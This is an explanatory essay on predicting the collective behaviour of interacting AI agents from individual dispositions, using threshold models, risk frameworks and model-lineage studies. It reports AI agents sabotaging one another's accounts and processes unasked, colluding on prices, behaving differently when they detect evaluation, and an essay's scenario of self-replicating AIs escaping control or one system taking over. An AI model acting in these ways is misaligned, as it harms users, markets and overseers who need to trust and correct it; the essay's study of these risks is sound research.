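# Ecosystems of interacting AI agents: can collective behaviour be predicted from individual dispositions?

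## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps. Most agents today combine a language model, which is a program trained to continue text, with tools, a memory and a set of instructions. Agents from several companies now act in the same markets, codebases and networks, so one agent's actions change the situation that others face. Some writers expect the result to resemble an ecosystem whose overall behaviour nobody chose. The question is whether that behaviour can be predicted from what is known about each agent. Sociologists asked the same question about crowds, and physicists about particles, long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

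### Models, instances and agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, sets four conditions that a system must meet to count as an agent. It must work with little human oversight. It must pursue a high-level objective by breaking it into subgoals, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step direction. It must change its surroundings directly, which requires write access to a computer. And it must handle loosely specified tasks of more than one kind. A chatbot that only answers questions fails several of these conditions.

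The words "agent" and "model" need separate meanings because many agents can share one model, and an agent's model can be changed while the rest of the agent stays the same. Nearly all of the 30 products in the same survey run on three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. (A model family is the set of models that one provider has built from related data, methods and weights.) Nine of the products let the customer choose between providers.

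*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) puts the distinction in symbols. An agent at time *t* consists of the parameters θ<sub>t</sub>, which are the numbers that training fixed inside the model, and the scaffold Σ<sub>t</sub>, which is everything that conditions the model and connects it to the outside world. Together they determine how likely the agent is to take each possible action. The model alone keeps nothing from one call to the next, so any continuity has to come from the scaffold. For example, the default instruction file in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) contains the line "You wake up fresh each session" and directs the agent to read separate files describing its character and its user, along with its own notes from that day and the day before.

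The running instance sits between the model and the agent. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) distinguishes several candidates in order to ask which of them, if any, might have a mind, and a forecaster needs the same distinctions. The model is an abstract function, given by an architecture and its weights. A physical instance is a piece of hardware running the model. It makes a poor unit of analysis because one conversation may move from a server in New York to another in Texas, while a single chip handles many conversations at once. A virtual instance is the model as it takes part in one conversation, regardless of which machines run it. If a different model takes over partway through, the successive virtual instances in that conversation form a thread. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, holds that people are talking to a virtual entity of this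 sort, tied to the memory of a conversation.

The philosopher passes over the model partly because the same weights produce very different behaviour in different contexts. This matters here too, because a tendency measured in a bare model may vanish once a company adds its own instructions and tools. Researchers therefore need to measure the agent as deployed, which may outlive thousands of instances.

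### Dispositions and aggregate outcomes

A disposition, sometimes called an agent's style, is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes dispositions as showing a characteristic manifestation under some stimulus condition. Solubility is easy to describe this way, since the manifestation is dissolving and the condition is being put into water. Fragility is harder, because glass that shatters is fragile but it is unclear whether wood that splinters is too. Words such as "cooperative" or "cautious", applied to an AI agent, are closer to "fragile" than to "soluble", because they don't specify what the agent does or when. A forecast must specify both. It must also give the probability that the agent takes that action in that situation, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions.

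A disposition is what a system tends to do, whereas a capability is what it can do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls dispositions "propensities" and compiles test items for 28 of them, including risk aversion, conformity and competitiveness. Each item tests for a leaning in one direction only, so detecting too much risk-taking and too little requires separate items. Researchers dispute whether language models have stable dispositions at all. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) bases the claim in its title on an analysis of dozens of models on questionnaires and behavioural tasks. If that claim holds generally, such profiles are not a reliable basis for forecasts.

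An aggregate outcome is a property of a whole population, not of any single agent. Examples include the share of agents that adopt a view, the total welfare of a group, and the collapse of a resource that its members share.

### The micro-to-macro problem

Social scientists use the term "micro-to-macro problem" for the question of how individual behaviour produces group outcomes. They usually illustrate it with a diagram by the sociologist James Coleman, known as Coleman's boat (Ylikoski 2021, *Understanding the Coleman boat*). Stoltz quotes an account that divides the diagram into three questions: how group conditions constrain individuals, how individuals choose under those constraints, and how their choices combine into a result for the group. Knowing individuals' dispositions answers only the second question.

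Sometimes collective behaviour can be predicted by counting individual dispositions. In an example from Max Weber, people in the street open their umbrellas when a shower starts. Each person is reacting only to the rain, so the number of open umbrellas can be predicted by counting the people who carry one and dislike getting wet. Counting is no longer enough when people react to one another.

The standard demonstration comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which considers people deciding whether to join a riot. Joining is safer when many others have joined, because the police can arrest only so many, and people differ in how much safety they want. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must be rioting before that person joins. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with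 threshold 0 breaks a window without any encouragement. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the riot ends with a single rioter. The instigator still breaks the window, but nobody else is willing to join a riot of one. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, and no survey of attitudes would tell the two crowds apart. Yet, as Granovetter remarks, a newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

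So nearly identical individuals can produce opposite collective outcomes. It is easy to take this as a proof that forecasting is hopeless, which it isn't, since the outcome in both squares follows by arithmetic from the list of thresholds. Write *F*(*x*) for the proportion of the crowd whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) for the proportion rioting at step *t*. At the next step the rioters are exactly those whose thresholds the current riot has reached:

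*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

The riot stops growing at the first level where *F*(*r*) = *r*. A summary that leaves out the gap at 1, such as an average, ruins the forecast. The calculation also requires that each person has only two options, sees the whole crowd, keeps the same threshold throughout and never leaves after joining. Someone who would join a riot at 50 per cent participation but leave at 90 per cent, for fear of reprisals, violates these conditions, and with enough such people the crowd may never settle at a stable size.

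Granovetter found the same sensitivity as in the example with the missing threshold when he used a bell-shaped distribution, the kind one expects when nothing special shapes people's preferences. He fixed the average threshold of 100 people at 25 and varied only the spread around it. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. A tipping point is a value like this, where a small change in some condition moves a population to a very different outcome.

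### What a forecast may aim at

People who disagree about whether collective behaviour is predictable often have different kinds of forecast in mind. The most ambitious kind specifies exactly who acts, in what order, and where it ends. This is possible in the square if every threshold is known. It is impossible when agents' responses are partly random, even if every probability is known, just as knowing that a coin is fair does not reveal the next toss.

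A forecast may aim instead at the distribution of outcomes over many runs. Granovetter imagined a large city where 1 per cent of people have a threshold of 0 per cent, another 1 per cent have a threshold of 1 per cent, and so on up to 99, and where each crowd is a random draw of 100 residents. The chance that a crowd contains no instigator, meaning nobody with a threshold of 0, is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.37, and then nobody riots. The chance that it contains one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1 is about 0.14, and then one person riots alone. So at most one person riots in just over half of all crowds, although everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city's make-up exactly. These odds are useful even though nobody could tell from the city's figures what a particular crowd will do. One observed run reveals little, since two cities with identical residents can have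 quite different histories.

The least demanding aim, and for many purposes the most useful, is to predict the regime, meaning the general kind of outcome a population settles into, and the tipping point at which that kind changes. Rough measurements may be enough for this. In the crowd with the bell-shaped distribution, an analyst who estimates the standard deviation at 10 when it is really 8 will still correctly predict no large riot, but one who estimates 12 when it is really 12.5 will fail to predict a riot that nearly everyone joins. A forecast needs more precision the closer the population is to a tipping point, and the forecaster may not know beforehand how close it is.

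### Deriving an outcome and simulating it

We can derive a collective outcome from individual dispositions, as the equation above does, or simulate it by building the population in a computer, letting it run and recording what happens. Granovetter had to do both. When he supposed that people give extra weight to what their friends do, repeated attempts to derive the distribution of outcomes failed, so his co-worker Douglas Danforth had a computer generate friendship networks and work out the result for each. In the crowd that had produced a riot of 100, the most common result was now a single rioter for most of the settings they tried. The crowd that had produced a riot of one rarely produced more than five or ten rioters.

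A simulation gives results only for the cases someone ran, while a derivation covers cases nobody has run and can locate a tipping point directly, but requires simplifying assumptions. When a simulation of AI agents calls the real language model for every decision, it is a small copy of the population. Running it shows how the group behaves without predicting that behaviour from the individual agents, but the results can be used to check predictions made in other ways.

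Derivations for AI agents rely on three ideas, and the crowd in the square already contains simple versions of all of them.

- A **response function** gives the probability that an agent takes an action, given what it sees other agents do. A threshold is the abrupt case, where the probability jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point.
- A **well-mixed population** is one in which every agent can meet or observe every other with equal chance. The people in the square, who all see the whole crowd, are well mixed; people who watch only their friends are not.
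- **Mean-field theory** replaces the separate influences on an agent with their average, so that the group outcome can be calculated. If a share *x* of a large, well-mixed population is acting, and each agent decides afresh with probability *f*(*x*), then the share acting in the next round is close to *f*(*x*), and the population can settle only where *f*(*x*) = *x*.

This last condition has the same form as the one for the riot. A crowd of people with different fixed thresholds can therefore follow the same equation as a population of identical agents with a graded response, so a theory developed for people who differ can also apply to copies of one model.

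### Why AI agents are easier to measure than people

With people, the main difficulty has always been measuring thresholds. Granovetter conceded that they are hard to measure with confidence before the behaviour happens. Researchers can infer them afterwards from the order in which people joined, but that explains little because it uses the outcome to explain itself. A better method is to learn how thresholds vary with characteristics such as age and education in one place, then use that relation to predict thresholds in another. David Dozier tried this in a 1977 dissertation on the adoption of family planning in 23 Korean villages, fitting the relation in 18 villages and making forecasts for the other five. When the fitted relation explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the forecasts were worse than those of ordinary statistical methods. When it explained more than half,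 they were far better, and many were almost perfectly accurate. However, the result is weakened because some of the background variables could not have been measured before the period studied began.

An AI agent's dispositions can be measured more directly. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) point out that a researcher can describe a social situation to a language model in a prompt, repeat the query often enough to estimate the probability of each answer, and then change one detail while holding the rest fixed. They measured response functions this way and used them to predict how posts spread. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared the advice of 25 models with human preferences in more than 2,000 everyday dilemmas. They asked ten different people about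 each dilemma, which shows how a population divides, and drew 20 answers from each model, which gives an estimate of that model's own disposition. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.11 for a probability near one half. But collecting more answers requires only more computing time, and earlier answers don't affect later ones unless someone gives the model a memory.

Some difficulties remain even with repeated querying. Granovetter insisted that a person's threshold is specific to a situation and can differ from one riot to the next, and a model's response may likewise be specific to the prompt used to measure it. An agent with a memory also changes as it runs, so repeating a query under the same conditions means restoring its files to the same state each time. Finally, a model may behave differently because it is being tested. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety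 Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. Such a model could not recognise a test prompt that exactly copied a real one, but test prompts are seldom exact copies, so the measured disposition may hold only in the test and not in the market or network where the agent will work.

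## Why many AI systems are expected to form an ecosystem

The expectation that AI agents will form something like an ecosystem rests on four premises:

1. Several providers stay in business, so no single company's models do all the work.
2. Their agents serve different users, who want different things.
3. The agents meet, because they draw on the same resources, trade in the same markets and read one another's messages.
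4. Users and developers respond to the results by changing instructions, switching models or shutting agents out.

If all four hold, the overall outcome results from many separate decisions, and nobody chooses it. It may still be predictable, as the size of the riot was in Granovetter's example.

The best-known version of the argument comes from Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They expected commercial pressure to bring agents together. Organisations were already adopting AI for financial trading and military strategy, agents that adapt and act without waiting for a person have an edge over systems that wait, and agents meet more often as their number grows. Copying software is also cheap, so a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of instances. Groups of advanced agents were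 still rare when the report came out in February 2025.

### Several providers, many users

Personal agents reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse in September, and *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes it as an agent that proactively helps people meet their goals. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026). OpenAI launched its rival product, Dots, also in September. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Dots were at first limited to subscribers paying $100 a month, but on 2 December OpenAI extended them to those paying $20, and to Europe. Different companies' agents now serve a very large public, but these figures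 don't measure how often one person's agent deals with another's.

Businesses mix providers too. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026), Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. Not all of this is agent activity, since one of Airbnb's models only summarises support cases.

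It is less certain that all of today's providers will last. Forlini cites reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and is struggling to raise $20 billion, a target it had already lowered. But if a provider failed, customers who had already downloaded its models' weights could keep running them, so those models would not disappear from the population at once. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system.

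Finding out which models are in use may be the harder problem for a forecaster. According to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products, which carry the original's training and behaviour without disclosing its origin. The committees' chairmen want to restrict Chinese models, but anyone trying to trace them would face the same difficulty. The models behind a well-known product can also change. At launch every Dot ran on a single model, GPT-6 Astra, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). In November OpenAI began routing different tasks to different models to save computing power, so one Dot may now show the dispositions of several.

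Differing aims can bring agents into conflict even when they share a model. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three instances of the same Claude model to rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, although nobody had asked for sabotage. The conflict ended in a truce in 98 per cent of 120 runs with Mythos 5, but in most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 it ended by force or was never settled. The researchers had seen similar behaviour in real use, but they wrote the conflicting aims into the instructions, so the experiment doesn't measure how often users' aims conflict in practice.

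### Where agents meet

Anthropic expects the volume of interaction between agents to become very large. The company writes that it could plausibly exceed all interaction involving people before anyone understands what makes such interactions go well. Some institutions would become hybrids of people and AI, and others would consist only of agents, wherever agents are faster or cheaper. Anthropic gives no figures for this forecast and describes true multi-agent systems as still in their infancy.

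Agents don't need to exchange messages to affect one another. Anthropic's researchers placed three to eight agents in a pricing game. The agents had identical wholesale costs and were told to maximise their own profits. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

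The owners of the platforms where agents meet can try to keep them out. United Airlines announced in *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) that it would bar unauthorised personal agents from its own platforms and from bookings through travel agencies. Smalley's *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats* (2026) reports that Bank of America had warned customers a week earlier never to give agents their passwords. It adds that banks and airlines are finding it harder to tell customers from their agents, which makes any such ban difficult to enforce.

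These bans are examples of the reactions in the fourth premise, and they complicate forecasting because the rules change as results come in. They don't give anyone control of the whole ecosystem. United can decide how people book its flights, but the overall outcome depends on all the airlines, banks, developers and users together. A regulator, or a company that most agents had to go through, would have much more control.

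### Failure modes and risk factors

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three failure modes for such a system, based on what the agents want and what people want from them. Miscoordination happens when agents that share a goal fail to cooperate, like two cars that block the road because both try to give way. Conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as in the fight over the programming language. Collusion happens when agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in the pricing game.

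They then list seven risk factors that can produce these failures:

- information asymmetries, where some agents know things that others don't;
- network effects, where a small change in the agents or their connections greatly changes the behaviour of the group;
- selection pressures, where training and competition favour undesirable behaviour;
- destabilising dynamics, where agents adapting to one another create feedback loops;
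- problems of commitment and trust, where agents cannot make credible promises, or use commitments to threaten others;
- emergent agency, where a collection of harmless systems acquires goals or capabilities that none of them had;
- multi-agent security, meaning attacks and weaknesses that exist only when there are many agents.

Most of these factors concern relations between agents, so testing a single agent can easily miss them. Hammond and colleagues object that developers test their systems in isolation. Their list shows where problems could arise but not how likely each kind is. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a short summary published alongside their report, acknowledged that most of the dynamics had not yet emerged. Anthropic's experiments have since produced conflict and collusion in the laboratory.

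### Three pictures of the ecosystem

Writers who accept the argument still disagree about what kind of ecosystem to expect. The most orderly possibility is a managed society of agents with rules and penalties. *Institutional AI* (2026) applies this idea to collusion in simulated markets where sellers choose how much to produce, and proposes governing the agents through public rules called governance graphs. It also describes work by Idowu and colleagues on which human remedies for cartels might carry over to AI, including sanctions, leniency for whistleblowers, audits and changes to market design. These remedies are harder to apply to AI because an agent can change its identity more easily than a company can, and it may be unclear which agent, or whose agent, is responsible for a collusive price. If this picture is right, predicting collective behaviour requires knowing the rules as well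 as the agents' dispositions.

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that breakthroughs will come from teams of AI agents that think differently. They object that developers, benchmarks and safety researchers all treat AI as a single system to be made as powerful as possible. They argue that diverse teams search more widely, let some members be careful while others speculate, and keep unpopular ideas alive for longer. They illustrate the last benefit with stomach ulcers. An influential mid-twentieth-century study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and only a few dissenters kept working on the correct explanation.

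The argument for a wider search relies on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In their model, each problem-solver improves a solution by its own method until it gets stuck, then passes it on. The group gets stuck only at a solution that none of its members can improve, and the more their methods differ, the fewer such solutions there are. Under the theorem's conditions, a diverse group can therefore outperform a group of the best individual solvers, whose methods may all get stuck on the same solutions.

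Anthropic's results give this hope mixed support. In one experiment, 45 agents with identical prompts shared a forum while looking for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Those running on Mythos Preview began to specialise and found 266 flaws, against 21 for agents working independently with about a quarter as much computation. But the independent agents had to search a narrower area, and within that area the two methods found about as many flaws for the same amount of computation. In another experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all had favoured the worse option, and the decisive facts were scattered among individual members. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups on the other models between 17 and 36 per cent. A single agent given all the facts was almost always right, so a group may fail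 to use knowledge that its members have. In both experiments each group consisted of copies of one model, so neither tested the diversity that Singer and Garzino Demo recommend. Their argument is about what people should build, and it gives little reason to think that competition will produce such diversity.

*The Next Ecology* (2026), an online essay, describes a population of AI systems that copy and modify themselves outside human control. Copies that obtained more money or computing power, by working online or breaking into servers, would spread, and a model running on its own server could test changes on its copies. The essay estimates that the hardware for a frontier model costs about a million dollars, which makes escape impractical for now, but it argues that the open-weight model Kimi 3 is capable enough and that cost is the only remaining obstacle. Its author suspects that self-replicating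 models will appear by the end of 2027. The author bases that date on personal judgement and an answer from the forecasting service FutureSearch, and the essay gives no example of a model that already pays for its own hardware and copies itself. In such a population, nobody would have a list of its members, and their dispositions could change with each generation.

### A few minds, or one

Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, doubts that there will be many independent actors. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in September 2025, he argued that large training runs and data centres bring such advantages that, without international coordination, one to five companies will end up in control. If each runs a million copies of one to three of its smartest AIs, all those copies will come from only one to 15 distinct systems, or "basically 10 minds". His main worry is who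 decides what those minds value, and he would like a democratic process to settle it.

Few model families underlie the products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed, which supports part of this argument, although businesses' use of Chinese models is evidence against it. Whether copies of a model act as one depends on where their aims come from. Kokotajlo has in mind superintelligent systems that act on their own values, and a million copies with the same values might well act as one. Today's agents take most of their aims from users, and three copies of one Claude model fought each other because their instructions differed. While that remains true, a few models can still make up a population with many conflicting aims.

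A small number of models would make one part of forecasting easier, because a laboratory could test every pairing. Ten models form only 55 pairings, counting each model with itself. However, copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes at the same time.

A more extreme possibility is that one system improves itself repeatedly, outgrows its rivals and takes control, leaving no ecosystem to forecast. This requires each gain in intelligence to make the next at least as easy, but many activities bring diminishing returns. The system's lead over its rivals also has to last. The House committees cite an American developer's finding that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu matched Mythos Preview at building cyber exploits, five months after people had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Even a system stronger than any single rival can be weaker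 than all of them combined.

One system may still come to dominate eventually, because that state would be hard to leave. If the chance of entering it were 2 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding it for 50 years would be 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36 per cent, and would keep falling towards zero after that. It would level off above zero only if the yearly chance shrank quickly enough. Empires have traditionally been limited by their rulers' reliance on generals and officials with ambitions of their own. An AI could send out copies of itself instead, which might raise the yearly chance.

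### Stability and values under competition

The relative stability of today's forests, economies and societies, which all contain many competing members, is weak evidence that a world of many AIs would be stable. People who are hopeful about such a world often cite it, but the systems that fell apart are no longer there to be seen. Suppose only one ecosystem in ten is stable and the rest collapse within a century. Every ecosystem more than a century old would then be stable, and someone who looked only at those would conclude that most ecosystems are. Losses that are easy to overlook include hundreds of cichlid fish species in Lake Victoria, most of the forest birds of Guam, and most start-up companies. This doesn't show that a population of AI agents would collapse.

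A stable population might also be one that people would dislike. Competition might strip away every value that doesn't help an AI gain resources or copy itself. But human values also came out of fierce competition. Groups that cooperate outcompete individuals who don't. Affection and fairness help hold these groups together, and anger deters cheats. On this view, competition among AIs could preserve something people would recognise as values, provided that power is roughly equal, so that a coalition can restrain any one member. The AIs must also be able to benefit each other, communicate well and remember who cheated.

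A standard calculation shows why memory matters. Two agents each earn 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while an agent that cheats a cooperating partner earns 5 and the partner earns nothing. After each round, another follows with probability *w*, and a partner who has been cheated never cooperates again. An agent then earns 3/(1 − *w*) on average by always cooperating and 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*) by cheating from the start. Cooperation earns at least as much when *w* is one half or more. If the partner forgets, or cannot recognise a cheat who returns under another name, there is no penalty and cheating earns more whatever the value of *w*.

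AI agents don't clearly meet these conditions. Anthropic observes that they enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to", and the gaps in power between them could become very wide. Other differences might produce cooperation without anything like human values. If agents could read one another's internal states, cheating might become impossible, and they would have little use for honesty as a virtue. People rely on rules such as "do not steal" because they cannot calculate every consequence, but agents with enough computing power could work out in each case whether cheating would benefit them. Two agents might also merge instead of bargaining, and a forecast based on a fixed list of agents would then no longer describe the population.

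## How far the comparison with species and sub-clades holds

Nobody can test every agent in a large population, so forecasters need a way to infer how untested agents will behave from the ones they have tested. Biologists make this kind of inference by looking at a species' relatives. If a newly discovered snake is a viper, they expect it to be venomous before anyone has tested it. If AI models are comparable to species, forecasters might be able to predict a model's behaviour from its relatives in the same way.

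A species is most commonly defined as a group of organisms that breed with one another and not with outsiders. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, and a sub-clade is a smaller clade within it. Birds, for example, are a sub-clade of the dinosaurs. Lizards, snakes, turtles and crocodiles don't form a clade without birds, because birds also descend from their last common ancestor. Language models don't breed, so the definition of a species fits them badly. A clade requires only descent, and many models descend from others through fine-tuning, in which a developer copies an existing model's weights and trains the copy further.

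Some writers use the comparison only as an image. Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) likens the spread of agents to the Cambrian era, about 500 million years ago, when simple organisms diversified into many species. Researchers who want to calculate something have to decide what corresponds to an organism, and their choices differ, so "AI is evolving" can mean at least three different things. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) treats a model as a population and each text it might produce as one member. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) treats each model as an individual that reproduces asexually. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) treats each running instance as an individual, and instances that share weights as a lineage that competes with other lineages.

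### From provider to running instance

The table shows one way to match the levels of an AI population with levels in biology.

| Level | Nearest counterpart in biology | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| A provider's model family | Clade | It leaves out descendants made by other organisations |
| Model generation | Sub-clade | A new generation may inherit data and methods but no weights |
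| Single model | Species without genetic variation | A retired model can return unchanged after years in storage |
| Fine-tuned version | Breed | It can appear within hours and can have several parents |
| Agent with instructions and memory | Organism shaped by its upbringing | Its owner can replace the model and keep the memory |
| Running instance | One shoot of a plant | Users can copy it or return it to an earlier state |

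The first row matters most in practice, because people usually sort models by company. *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule on models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, by counting two models as related if the same organisation had released both. The rule found only a third of the pairs with a documented relationship, because so many developers build on other organisations' work. Vicuna, from the research group LMSYS, and Orca 2, from Microsoft, both descend from Meta's Llama, and Airbnb's customised versions of Qwen belong to Alibaba's clade. Sorting by company should work better in a population of mostly closed models, which outsiders cannot freely copy.

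A single model can behave differently depending on which company sells access to it. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers to requests such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". Each model strongly favours certain answers, and these differ from model to model. Bruckner also compared versions of the same model sold by different companies. In 10 of 34 comparisons, the answers differed as much as those of different models. One possible cause is that some companies compress the weights to save money. A forecaster who has tested a model through one company therefore can't assume that the result holds for agents that use it through another.

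### Guessing behaviour from relatives

To guess a model's disposition from its lineage, a forecaster has to identify its relatives, and those relatives have to share the disposition. Researchers have had much more success identifying relatives than showing that relatives share dispositions.

Developers often don't disclose what a model descends from, so researchers infer it from the model's outputs. Yax and colleagues borrowed their method from population genetics. They treat a prompt as a gene and the token that a model produces next as an allele, which is one variant of a gene. (A token is a word or part of a word.) They cut off lines of mathematics or computer code partway through and had each model continue 128 of these fragments, 32 times each. If *P*<sub>1</sub>(*a*|*g*) is the share of times that the first model continues fragment *g* with token *a*, and *P*<sub>2</sub>(*a*|*g*) is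 the same for the second, their similarity is

*S* = Σ *P*<sub>1</sub>(*a*|*g*) *P*<sub>2</sub>(*a*|*g*) / √[Σ *P*<sub>1</sub>(*a*|*g*)² × Σ *P*<sub>2</sub>(*a*|*g*)²]

where each sum runs over all fragments and tokens. The genetic distance is −log *S*. Suppose there is only one fragment, "I", and one model continues it with "like" 80 per cent of the time and "prefer" 20 per cent, while another splits evenly between them. Then *S* is 0.5/√(0.68 × 0.5), or about 0.86, and the distance is about 0.15. Two models that always agree have a distance of zero, and the distance between two that never agree is infinite.

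A standard algorithm then turns the table of distances into a tree. For five models in the Mistral family with histories published by their developers, the mathematics fragments gave exactly the right tree. The code fragments gave the right branches but put the root in the wrong place. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, the method mostly grouped models by family. It works less well for models available only through a chat service, because the service adds its own text to each prompt, so the models no longer complete the same fragment. This affected 31 of the 45 closed models. The limitation is serious here because most of the agents in the survey of 30 products run on closed models from three companies.

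Wu and colleagues compared whole answers instead of first tokens. They put 600 questions to each of 305 models, used another model to convert the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compressed the result into a short list that they call the model's DNA. The best version of the method ranked a related pair above an unrelated one about 99 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the method of Yax and colleagues. But each test used only about 33 pairs, and the unrelated pairs were drawn at random from all 305 models, which made the task easier than telling closely related models from distantly related ones.

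The name "DNA" is misleading in one respect, because Wu and colleagues calculate a model's DNA from its behaviour. An organism's DNA is separate from its behaviour, so biologists can discover whether one influences the other. Wu and colleagues prove that models with similar DNA behave similarly, but this follows from their definition and doesn't show that descent determines behaviour.

Bruckner's one-word answers are much cheaper evidence, at about 21 cents per model. Assigning each model to its nearest neighbour's family was right 59.5 per cent of the time, compared with 18.4 per cent by chance. That is too unreliable to establish a single model's ancestry, but it can reveal suspicious cases. One company's flagship product, sold under its own brand, gave answers indistinguishable from those of an open-weight Qwen model. A similar method could help detect the renamed models that worried the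 House committees.

For the second step, Yax and colleagues tested whether genetic distance predicts performance. They fitted a statistical model to the benchmark scores of all families but one, then used it to predict the scores of the remaining family. The correlation between predicted and true scores averaged 0.68, and the predictions explained about 48 per cent of the variation. This is only a modest improvement on guessing the average score for every model. If guessing the average gives a typical error of 10 points, explaining 48 per cent of the variation reduces it to 10 × √0.52, or about 7 points.

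The prediction also used each model's distances from many others rather than its documented ancestry. It shows that models that complete text in similar ways tend to get similar benchmark scores, whether or not they share an ancestor. And these scores measure capabilities, not dispositions.

Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, compared answers from 32 models in six families to 10,000 benchmark questions. For 21 of the 32, the model with the most similar answers belonged to the same family. Chance would produce about five such matches, so family is an informative but imperfect guide. The number fell to 14 when the researchers compared how each model's answers relate to one another, instead of matching answers question by question. Models that share a family name can also differ greatly. GPT-2, from 2019, had the greatest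 average distance from the other models in the study, which included later members of its own family. Families also seem to be growing more alike, which makes membership less informative.

Qiao and colleagues also measured how well the distances fit a tree. Any four models can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split has a sum, the distance within one pair plus the distance within the other. In a perfect tree, the two largest sums are equal. The average departure from this rule was only 1.5 per cent of the greatest distance between any two models, although the worst cases reached 12 to 16 per cent. However, a good fit is weak evidence of descent, because models that were all equally far apart would also fit a tree perfectly, with every branch leaving from one point.

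None of these four studies directly measured a disposition such as caution or readiness to cooperate. Lineage gives a forecaster a reasonable first guess about an untested model and a good reason to test its closest relatives first. It can't replace testing the model itself, because dispositions can change even from one generation of a model to the next.

### Heredity, variation and selection

Evolution by natural selection requires individuals to vary, pass on their traits, and reproduce at rates that depend on those traits. Lo and Zhao argue that AI lineages increasingly meet these conditions. They replicate when companies deploy more copies or train new models on their outputs, they vary through training, and they compete for computing power, capital and attention. Each condition holds in some form, but the details differ from biology in ways that affect forecasts.

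A copy of a model inherits everything from the original, but a new model developed from it inherits much less exactly. Laufer and colleagues traced descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, where one IBM model had 146 recorded descendants over as many as five generations. They compared the models' metadata (labels such as licence, language and task) and found that relatives resembled one another more than random pairs did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

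Random mutation would tend to make children resemble their parent more than each other. Suppose each child has a probability *m* of changing a given trait, so it matches its parent with probability 1 − *m*. If each change produces a different new value, two siblings match only when neither has changed, which has the lower probability (1 − *m*)². If every change produces the same new value, siblings also match when both have changed, which raises the probability to (1 − *m*)² + *m*². This exceeds 1 − *m* when *m* is more than one half. In this simple model, siblings therefore resemble each other more than their parent only if changes are frequent and lead to the same value.

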